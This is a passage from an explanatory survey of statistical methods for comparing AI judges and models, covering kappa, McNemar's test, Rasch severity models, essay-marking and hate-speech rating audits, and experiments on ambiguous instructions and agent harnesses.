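| Lopsided split | 200 | 90 | 30 | 680 | 88% | 0.69 | 30 |
| Even split | 200 | 60 | 60 | 680 | 88% | 0.69 | 0 |

In the lopsided case, A flags 290 comments and B flags 230. If their labels were unrelated, the systems would agree on 0.29 × 0.23 + 0.71 × 0.77, or about 61% of comments. Kappa is therefore 0.69. The even split gives the same value to two decimal places, so kappa does not show that A flags more readily than B.

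Kappa also depends on how common flags are. If both systems had flagged only 20 comments together and passed 860, with the same 60 disagreements each way, they would still agree on 88%, but kappa would fall to 0.18. This makes it risky to compare kappas from different sets of comments.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores the agreements and looks only at how the disagreements split. If $b$ is the number of comments that only A flags and $c$ the number that only B flags, the statistic is

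$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A split of 90 to 30 gives 60²/120 = 30, and a split of 60 to 60 gives 0. If neither system were readier to flag, each disagreement would be like the toss of a coin, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The chance of a split as uneven as 90 to 30 would be less than one in ten million. (The same calculation can compare one system's labels before and after someone edits the comments.)

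Two systems can read the task differently and still produce a statistic of 0. Suppose the 60 comments that only A flags are all friendly sentences containing a slur, and the 60 that only B flags are all hostile sentences without one. The systems disagree consistently on each kind of comment, but in opposite directions, so the disagreements cancel in the total. Testing each kind separately would reveal the difference, since each split is 60 to 0 and gives a statistic of 60. But the researcher has to choose the kinds in advance, because there are so many ways to divide 1,000 comments that some are bound to look lopsided by chance.

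A small statistic can also result simply from having too few comments. To show that two systems are practically the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap between them is smaller than a limit set in advance. The same kind of test can be used to compare models with human annotators.

A large test statistic can overstate the evidence because the test assumes that disagreements are independent. If the 90 comments that only A flags come from 15 sentences, each repeated with six different target groups, they provide far fewer than 90 independent observations.

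### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

A split of 90 to 30 might mean that A is readier to flag comments of every kind, or that A differs from B on one kind only. Educational testing has a standard tool for separating these possibilities, the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each influence on a rating its own term. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to comments that judges rate by answering several questions, such as whether the comment is insulting:

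$$\ln\left(\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}\right) = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives comment $n$ response $k$ to question $i$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the response one step lower, for example "agree" where $k$ is "strongly agree". The left-hand side is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the higher response, and its unit is the logit. The terms on the right are:

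- $\theta_n$, how hateful comment $n$ is
- $\alpha_j$, the severity of judge $j$
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of question $i$, which is higher for "this comment calls for killing" than for "this comment is insulting"
- $\tau_k$, the threshold for moving from response $k-1$ to response $k$

A pass/fail mark, for example, has only one step. If the right-hand side is 0, the odds are even and the chance of a pass is 50%. A judge who is 0.5 logits more severe lowers the right-hand side to −0.5. The odds of a pass are then $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61 to 1, and the chance is 0.61/1.61, or about 38%. The same extra severity changes the chance less when the outcome is more certain, lowering a 90% chance to 85%.

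Severity in this model means a tendency to give lower responses. A severe essay marker gives low marks. In the hate-speech ratings, however, a higher response means "more hateful", so a severe judge flags fewer comments, whereas people usually expect a strict moderator to flag more.

The model can only place judges relative to one another. If every comment were one logit more hateful and every judge one logit more severe, the two changes would cancel and the ratings would be the same. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point, for instance at the average judge or at a human score. With two systems and no outside reference, the model may show that A is 0.5 logits more severe than B, but it can't show whether A is too severe or B too lenient.

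Raters seem to differ more in severity when a task leaves more to interpretation. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025) compared how three trained people, a program trained on human scores, and GPT-4 scored science teachers' written comments on classroom videos. The variance in severity was 0.249 (a standard deviation of about half a logit) for comments on the pupils' ideas. It was 6.343 (a standard deviation of about 2.5 logits) for comments on how the teacher in the video had responded, which Yang and colleagues consider the more interpretive task. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because a variance estimated from five raters is very rough and the two tasks may have differed in other ways.

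### An audit of twelve essay markers

The most detailed evidence on severity comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a pre-registered audit whose hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before the data came in. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each essay at least three times. Including the extra checks, the audit recorded 110,571 model calls.

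On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the twelve models' average marks spanned 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Yet correlation with human scores, the usual check on such markers, was nearly the same for all twelve, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure constant gaps, so it would stay the same if a marker took 100 points off every essay.

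Trained human markers differ much less than the models do. Two trained people had marked each of the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the highest and lowest averages among eleven markers will usually be further apart than the averages of two. Standard deviation avoids this problem, and by that measure the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

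Since every model marked every Portuguese essay several times, Sunkavalli could also divide the variation in marks by its source. About 60% came from the essays and their topics, 17% from the models' overall severity, 15% from particular models being unusually harsh or lenient on particular essays or topics, and only 8% from run-to-run noise. Setting the temperature to zero changed each model's severity by at most nine points. Running a model repeatedly therefore makes its mark more stable but no closer to the human one.

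Severity often differed considerably between versions of the same model. Sonnet 4.5 gave 45 points more than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 fewer than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 gave 19 fewer than Opus 4.5, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 more than Nova Lite, and Llama 4 Maverick gave 71 fewer than Llama 3.3. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, so a finding that "Claude is more severe than Llama" holds only for particular versions. The models may also not be the only source of the differences, since Sunkavalli reached all of them through one hosting platform and could not separate a change in the model from a change in the software that serves it.

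One of the audit's predictions was that a new version would change severity but not agreement with human scores. This was wrong, because agreement also changed in four of the five cases.

Severity also depended on the instructions. An independent rewording of the Portuguese marking guide left the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.56 when the English guide was reworded. Asking for one overall mark instead of five sub-scores made some models more severe and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Part of a model's severity therefore seems to be a response to particular wording, which is much closer to a difference in interpretation than to a fixed trait.

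A single number for severity can also hide differences between weak and strong essays. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this is regression to the mean. Every human score contains some luck, and the essays with the highest scores tend to have had good luck, so any second marker will on average score them lower. The English essays allowed a fairer check, because Sunkavalli could sort them by one person's marks and compare the models with the other person's. The pattern held in two of the four English sets, vanished in one and reversed in one.

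Correcting for severity by subtracting each model's average gap from the human scores, measured on 100 essays, reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passing. The correction cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that should have failed by the human score.

The audit also examined halo, which in human marking means that a marker's overall impression of an essay spills over into every sub-score, so that a well-argued essay also gets a generous mark for grammar. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after the Rasch model had accounted for essay quality and marker severity. The pre-registered comparison suggested that models had slightly more halo than trained people, but it compared Portuguese essays with English ones.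 When the models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the two human markers, none had more halo than the human marker who showed more of it. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

Because of the halo effect, five sub-scores may amount to little more than one judgment. If system A gives lower marks than system B on all five criteria, it does not necessarily interpret all five differently. Requesting each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect, so this is a sensible precaution.

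### Differences that depend on the item

Differential functioning means that a judge treats one group of cases differently from what the judge's overall severity predicts. To measure it, researchers add a term to the Rasch model. If $m$ is the group that a comment targets, then

$$\ln\left(\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}\right) = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \beta_{jm} - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

and a positive $\beta_{jm}$ means that judge $j$ is more reluctant than usual to give hateful ratings to comments about group $m$. A similar term for each pair of judge and question shows whether a judge treats one question differently from the rest.

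Sachdeva and Boudol used both kinds of term to compare nine models with human raters. The comments came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments on ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings, so that the models' severities would be on the same scale as the humans'.

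All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they gave hateful ratings more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. If GPT-5.4 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring responses, this 1.09-logit difference means Llama would choose the more hateful one about 75% of the time. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe and so closer to people (correlation 0.52).

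The differences between questions are better evidence about interpretation. All nine models were more likely to label a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but generally less likely to label it as dehumanizing a group, calling for violence or calling for genocide. A general readiness to flag comments can't explain both patterns. Sachdeva and Boudol examined the comments with the largest gaps between people and models, and concluded that the models interpreted the extreme questions more literally. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people labeled it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. Both people and models labeled it violent, but 75% of people also labeled it genocidal, while only one of the nine models did. The explanation is plausible, but it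 rests on a few comments chosen for their large gaps.

Two systems can also differ in how they judge comments about particular groups. All nine models were more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely than expected to rate comments about gay people that way. For comments about Black people, the less capable models were all more likely than expected to give hateful ratings, while the more capable ones were generally less likely. A researcher who compared one of the least capable models with one of the most capable would therefore find a systematic difference on these comments, even after adjusting for each model's overall severity.

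Some of these differences may come from the questionnaire's layout. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the question order, so that genocide came first, most models became more severe. The change was significant for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses fell by almost half. However, the reversed prompt also left out an example of what "dehumanizes" means, so order may not be the only cause.

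The study also shows how agreement coefficients can mislead. It should take a more hateful comment to move a judge from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree", so the thresholds $\tau_k$ should rise from one response to the next. They did not for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, which suggests that the models were not using the five responses as an ordered scale. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected coefficient for any number of judges) of 0.758.

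### Which cases are hard to judge

A residual is the gap between the rating a judge gave and the rating the Rasch model predicts. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used residuals to ask whether people and language models find the same cases hard. They call the average size of a case's residuals its residual hardness. For example, if the Rasch model predicts a 4 from each of three raters and they give 2, 4 and 5, the gaps are 2, 0 and 1, so the case's residual hardness is 1.

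Eight people and 17 small open language models of at most 14 billion parameters rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings. The two groups agreed moderately on which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but barely at all on which cases were hard (0.09). With only the three human experts and the seven largest models included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09.

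The mismatch was greatest for consistency and coherence. A case counted as hard if its residual hardness was above its group's median. By that measure, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the models and 51% for people, while 35% of the coherence ratings were hard for the models and 57% for people. Checking a summary's claims against an article differs from judging how coherent the summary is, so models and people may well have different weaknesses.

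The weak correlation probably exaggerates the difference. An average over three or eight human ratings is a noisy measure of how hard a case is, and noise would lower the correlation even if both groups struggled with the same cases. Residuals also can't distinguish a case with two defensible readings from one that raters got wrong. Because the study compares a panel of people with a panel of models, it does not show how much any two systems differ. Its main practical lesson for comparing two systems is that even if their scores rise and fall together, they can still disagree about particular cases for reasons that overall severity does not capture.

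### Anchors and measurement invariance

A difference in overall severity and a difference on particular items are partly two descriptions of the same data. Suppose system B is one logit more reluctant than system A to flag insults and slurs, but equally ready to flag threats. We could say either that B is as severe as A but treats insults and slurs differently, or that B is one logit more severe but makes an exception for threats. Both descriptions predict the same labels.

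To choose between the two descriptions, researchers need anchors, items they assume both systems treat alike. The first description is right if threats are the anchor, and the second is right if insults and slurs are. If B were one logit more reluctant on all three kinds, researchers could not tell from the data whether it had a higher threshold in general or read each category more narrowly. The same caution applies to the nine hate-speech models. Each model's terms for the separate questions measure how far it departs from its own overall severity, so its readiness on one question partly reflects its reluctance on others.

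Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors to find test questions whose difficulty changes in translation. They compare languages rather than systems, but face the same problem. If every question is one logit harder in Swahili than in English, the models may be less able in Swahili, or the translation may have made every question harder. For each language, they chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They used these anchors to put the English and translated versions on one scale, then checked which of the other questions had still become easier or harder.

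About a hundred models, all under 20 billion parameters, answered each test. On mathematics problems in 11 languages, an average of 48.3% of the questions Dhar and colleagues checked had shifted significantly relative to English, and the average shift was 1.14 logits. On a general-knowledge test in seven languages, 31.8% had shifted, and the average shift was 1.50 logits. These are large effects for questions that are supposed to be the same. But the method would miss a translation problem that affected every question equally, because the rankings would stay the same and the anchors would shift with the other questions.

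Psychologists call the property that these questions lack measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers must establish it before they interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's. If $X$ stands for the answers to a test, $\xi$ for the trait it measures and $g$ for a group of test takers, invariance requires that

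$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of answers. In other words, once we know how extraverted someone is, knowing which group they belong to should tell us nothing more about how they will answer.

Personality test scores can mislead when a system gives every question the same answer. Many tests reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A system that answers 4 out of 5 to both gets 4 on the first and 2 on the second, an average of 3. Human averages on one such test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so the system would look like a typical person even though its answers don't measure extraversion.

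The same problem arises when both test takers are language models. Sühr and colleagues point to MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Extra training on legal questions would raise a model's average considerably, but nobody would say the model had become more intelligent in general. Two models may therefore reach the same average through different abilities, so the average can't be read as a measure of one trait that both have to the same degree. Sühr and colleagues accept that such tests are still useful for ranking models on the task itself.

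Checking for invariance between two systems is difficult because the standard methods compare the answers of many test takers in each group. Two systems are only two test takers, unless repeated runs or different prompts count as separate ones. Sühr and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, noting that researchers sometimes treat a model as an individual and sometimes as a population, and have not agreed on when each is appropriate.

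## Experiments with tasks that have more than one valid reading

A statistical test can show that two systems' outputs differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with how the systems read the task. Researchers can test interpretation more directly by writing instructions with two or more valid readings, each of which leads to a recognisably different output. They run every system many times on every instruction and count how often it acts on each reading. A system's default is the reading it acts on most often.

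The following example is invented. The instruction is "Delete the old reports and invoices", and the folder holds old and new files of both kinds. If "old" describes both nouns, the new invoices survive. If it describes only the reports, every invoice goes. The files left in the folder therefore show which reading the system acted on. Four systems each get ten instructions of this type, 20 times per instruction, and the table gives the runs in which the new invoices (or their counterparts) survived:

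| | Instructions 1–5 | Instructions 6–10 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 97% |
| System B | 3 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 4% |
| System C | 49 of 100 | 51 of 100 | 50% |
| System D | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 50% |

Systems A and B have opposite defaults. If system C splits about evenly on every instruction, it has no default and its variation is noise. System D has the same total as C but hardly ever varies on any one instruction. Its default depends on the instruction, perhaps on how naturally "old" goes with the second noun. A researcher who ran each instruction once could not tell C from D, because both would spare the new files about half the time. Three runs would not be enough either, since a system that picks at random gives the same reading all three times in a quarter of cases.

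The counts show that A and B differ systematically, but they don't reveal why or which default the user wanted. B might be unable to apply the reading it rarely picks. A researcher can check this by stating that reading explicitly, as in "Delete the old reports and the old invoices." Or B might recognize that the instruction is ambiguous but proceed anyway, where another system would stop and ask. To test this, the researcher has to give the systems a way to ask and record when they use it.

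### Spelling out the reading

The word "not" has several established readings in logic, which makes it good material for this design. Suppose a rulebook states that Ann is on duty if Ben is not, and that Ben is on duty if Ann is not. Is Ann on duty? Two accounts fit the rules, one with Ann on duty and one with Ben, and the answer depends on the reading:

- On the credulous reading the answer is yes, because Ann is on duty in at least one account.
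- On the sceptical reading it is no, because she is not on duty in every account.
- On the "well-founded" reading it is undefined.
- On the procedural reading, which counts a statement as false once every attempt to prove it has failed, the search goes round in circles and never ends.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, generated 120 sets of rules and used logic solvers to work out the answer under each of four readings. They gave every set to six models five times, once without naming a reading and once naming each of the four. Without a named reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer on all 120 sets. Both gave a definite answer when the consistent accounts agreed, and answered "cannot be determined" when the accounts differed or none existed. Both also followed every named reading correctly each time, so their default was a choice among readings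 they could apply.

This agreement is a little weaker than the figure of 120 suggests, because all four readings give the same answer on 30 of the sets, and the other 90 are variations on three logical patterns.

Weaker models could not always apply a reading even when it was named. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost perfect on three readings but scored 81% on the well-founded one. It correctly worked out that the circular rules left a value undefined, then treated the value as false in the next step. Llama 3 8B scored between 31% and 67%, depending on the reading. The three open models Bao and colleagues tested had no consistent default reading, and their answers often changed when the same rules came in a different order. A researcher who ran only the version without a named reading might have taken Llama's answers for a different interpretation of "not", although Llama could not reliably apply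 any of the four readings.

When a system sticks to its default reading after a clarification, the cause is harder to diagnose. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that models sometimes seem to ignore a clarification because they assume the most salient reading, and suggests that they may lack the facts to answer the question in its other sense. One precaution is to check that the systems can do a task before making it ambiguous. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, removes information only from tasks that GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each completed at least once in three attempts with full instructions.

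### When a model always picks the same reading

Some coding tools check whether a request is ambiguous by asking a model for several programs, running them on the same inputs and grouping the programs that behave alike. If there is more than one group, the tool asks the user a question. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether ambiguous requests do lead models to write programs that behave differently. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B on standard coding problems and on ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of them.

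Variation increased on average, but often there was none. On the altered versions of MBPP, a set of 378 short Python problems, all ten programs behaved alike for 50% to 73% of the tasks. For 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten behaved alike and failed the original tests, compared with 10% to 16% of the unaltered tasks. Richter and Papadakis call this "detrimental semantic collapse". When all ten programs match, the programs alone don't show whether they follow the reading the user wanted.

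One of the unaltered problems is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number of either kind, while the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. The problem description allows both readings, so this is a case of task indeterminacy, and Claude's program is wrong only by the standard of those tests. The collapse rates for the altered tasks need similar caution, because they count departures from what the original problem intended, and some of the "wrong" programs may be valid answers to the altered text.

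On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the models settled on one wrong behaviour for 18% to 32% of the original problems. Making the descriptions vaguer hardly changed the rate, so these errors are probably due to limited ability.

Ten samples also can't rule out that a model sometimes picks another reading. If it does so with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of missing that reading in $k$ independent samples is $(1-\epsilon)^k$. For this chance to be at most $\delta$, the researcher needs

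$$k \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)}$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, ten matching samples show only that other readings come up less than about 26% of the time, and 25 samples lower this bound to about 11%. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over \$391 for the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Part of this consistency seems to come from training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by asking each for 50 English translations of short Chinese sentences. Translation is a neat test because the English often has to commit to one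 reading. One Chinese phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat", and another can mean "fully sealed parcel" or "all the sealed parcels". The table gives the share of translations for each reading, leaving out unclear ones:

| | Cat that protects / protect the cat: base | Tuned | Fully sealed / all sealed: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 36% / 46% | 100% / 0% | 62% / 26% | 100% / 0% |
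| Qwen3 14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% | 24% / 70% | 96% / 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% / 42% | 100% / 0% | 18% / 60% | 0% / 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% | 52% / 38% | 100% / 0% |

After tuning, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, two sizes of the same model, always read the first phrase in opposite ways. Tuning also reversed Qwen3 14B's existing preference, since the base version mostly wrote "all sealed" and the tuned version nearly always wrote "fully sealed". Mo and colleagues chose these phrases as illustrations, so the results don't show how common such reversals are. For other phrases, every model had the same default. All eight versions translated one ambiguous sentence as "it protects the weak" rather than "it's the weak that protect it" at least 92% of the time, probably because people write about protecting the weak far more often.

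To measure the effect over thousands of sentences, Mo and colleagues grouped each model's translations by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy,

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of translations with meaning $i$. The entropy is 0 if all 50 translations mean the same and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B it averaged 1.61 on ambiguous sentences and 1.31 on similar unambiguous ones. For the tuned version the averages were 0.44 and 0.38. Mo and colleagues conclude that base models keep more readings open and that tuning makes models overconfident.

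The figures for unambiguous sentences weaken that conclusion. Most of the base model's variety also appears when a sentence has only one reading, so much of it must come from loose translation. Ambiguity raised the tuned version's entropy by a larger proportion than the base version's in four of the five pairs for which Mo and colleagues report both. Tuned models commit to one reading much more often, but they may be about as sensitive to ambiguity as they were before tuning.

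Most models did little better than guessing when asked to say in one word whether a sentence was ambiguous. But when Qwen3 32B explained its reasoning about a phrase that can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", it described both readings, decided that one was more natural and then called the phrase unambiguous. So if a model always gives the same reading, or even denies that a sentence is ambiguous, that is only weak evidence that it cannot produce the other reading.

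### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's ability to recognise ambiguity from its policy on asking about it. The models follow instructions for building with coloured blocks, such as "stack three blue blocks" followed by "stack two blocks to the left". The second instruction leaves out the colour, and the natural assumption is that it stays blue. This kind of assumption is always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but for the other, Literal Lisa, it is right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions, and the model sees the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn which speaker to trust.

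In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after building each structure. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 0.1 points lower. When instructions were complete, the speaker made no difference. GPT-5.1 and Gemini seem to have learned that Lisa was unreliable only when she left something out.

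In another experiment, the models could ask a question before building. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. Asking is worthwhile when the natural assumption is right less than 75% of the time, so a builder should ask Lisa about her omissions and trust Pia. Over the 40 instructions, a builder who made no other mistakes would score 340 points by asking only Lisa, 280 by asking both speakers about every omission, and 240 by never asking.

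None of the models came close to the best policy:

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence to the speaker more than the other models, yet it asked Lisa nothing. Someone looking only at its questions would have concluded that it did not recognise the problem. Gemini asked about nearly every omission, regardless of who was speaking. In this experiment, the two models differed mainly in their policy on when to ask, and that policy depends on the penalty for asking. In a pilot with no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

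Bila and colleagues compared the models with people who had done the same building task. People's confidence depended on the speaker more than any model's did. The 40 people who asked at least one question asked on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. This supports the claim that people adapt their questions to the speaker. But the comparison with the models is loose, because people lost no points for asking, and the other 40 never asked. The three models are also not typical. Bila and colleagues left out Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 because their confidence was always at the maximum, and a difference in recognising ambiguity might well have appeared if those two had been included.

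Guessing without asking is more harmful if a model then holds on to the guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one message at a time to 15 models, all now old. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. The models' best runs were only slightly worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that the models filled in missing details early and then relied too heavily on their first attempts. Since an early guess can decide the rest of a conversation, comparing two systems in conversation requires more repeated runs than comparing them on single instructions.

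Questions about other people's motives often have no answer that can be checked. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 short descriptions of situations that raise such questions, such as a supervisor being unusually cold in two meetings. The researchers judged that only nine of the 72 responses really left the question open. GPT-4o most often settled on one account of what had happened. Gemini gave advice that assumed a particular reading in all 24 of its responses, and Claude did so in 16. Claude usually hedged while still favouring one explanation.

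Yuan and colleagues describe the models' accounts as confident but conflicting. That may be right, but they counted styles of response, not how often two models contradicted each other about the same situation. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so a contradiction could be random variation. Nine of the 72 responses were counted as leaving the question open, but that low count depends on a strict rule, applied by a single coder, that any advice resting on one reading closes the question. Of the 63 that failed this test, only 29 settled on a single account of events. The other 34 may reflect a policy of always offering a next step more than a firm view of what the supervisor was thinking.

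In a larger study, *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferred readings and expressed certainty separately. They wrote 604 ambiguous social episodes and asked eight models to list plausible explanations. About 40% of Llama 3.3 70B's explanations were negative, the highest share of any model, but under 1% used high-certainty wording, the lowest share. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 23% and 9%. A model can therefore lean strongly towards one kind of reading while sounding tentative about each explanation. A judge model graded each response once, so the measured leanings also depend on how it read the explanations.

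Fong and colleagues found that models gave more certain answers when a scripted user kept asking about the same event without adding facts. The final message asked for a clearer answer, which could explain the increase by itself, so they also sent that message without the earlier conversation. The answers after a conversation were still more certain. The researchers suggest that models treat repeated questions as a sign that the user is unhappy with uncertainty. If so, a difference in confidence between two systems may partly come from differences in how they respond to pressure.

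### The same model in different software

When a model works as an agent, it runs inside a harness, the software that assembles its context and lets it use tools. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the harness matters when instructions have gaps. They took 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or scheduling a meeting, and wrote six underspecified versions of each, in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full instruction is to report the number of lines in a file, and the version with an ambiguous goal is to give "a suitable summary". Five models ran in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

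Huang and colleagues count a run as successful if it finishes the task and keeps to its constraints. The success rate was 76.5% with full instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal, and 12.5% with a missing goal. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best two models with full instructions but the worst two on average across the underspecified versions.

The ranking also depended on the harness, as two of the models show:

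| | Success, full instructions | Success, underspecified | Runs that asked for clarification, underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw | 35.4% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in NullClaw | 76.4% | 26.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw | 84.7% | 24.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in NullClaw | 84.7% | 16.2% | 10.5% |

On the underspecified tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by almost seven points in OpenClaw, but DeepSeek led by ten in NullClaw. DeepSeek's poor result in OpenClaw may have little to do with ambiguity, because it did badly there even with full instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in both harnesses when the instructions were complete, so its eight-point gap between them on the underspecified tasks probably reflects how the model and harness together handle missing information.

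The clarification rates are just as hard to attribute to a model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in nearly half of its runs in NullClaw and hardly ever in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw. Which model asked more therefore depended on the harness. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as a failure, and the success rates partly reflect how often the agents asked.

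Some differences did hold in every harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 23.5% to 26.0% of underspecified runs across the four harnesses and beat GPT-5.6 Luna in each. This is reasonable evidence that the models differ, at least on these tasks and in these harnesses. It is weaker evidence that they interpret tasks differently, because Huang and colleagues scored every run against the one intended task and did not count which reading each agent chose. An agent that gave a sensible summary of the file instead of a line count would have failed.

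The versions with missing constraints are the clearest example of this limit. Agents finished 77.5% of those runs, slightly more than with full instructions, but none counted as a success. In the scheduling task, the full instruction forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops that rule and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful, but the scoring still applies the rule. An agent that opened those files had followed its instruction, so the zero success rate is weak evidence about bias or the ability to recognise a gap.

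## Experiments that give different systems the same written rule

A system that receives an incomplete instruction has to guess, and the obvious remedy is to write down a rule. AI companies publish long documents of this kind, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI's "model spec", which set out principles for how their models should behave. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model picks which of two responses better follows a written principle, and another model then learns from these choices. Two models that interpret the principle differently could therefore teach different behaviour from the same text. Several research groups have tested for such differences by keeping a rule fixed and changing the system that applies it.

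### Broad and narrow readings of one rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution into rules for a single response, for example that it must "minimize existential risks for humanity". Five open models (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B) then judged whether responses from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied with the rules. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

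The study borrows two ways of reading from American law. A textualist goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, while a purposivist asks what problem the authors wanted to solve. To find out how a model reads a rule when nobody tells it how, He and colleagues took these steps:

1. They asked the model for a verdict with no guidance.
2. They asked again with a "narrow" instruction, to apply the rule exactly as written and not guess at its purpose.
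3. They asked again with a "broad" instruction, to serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the literal text.
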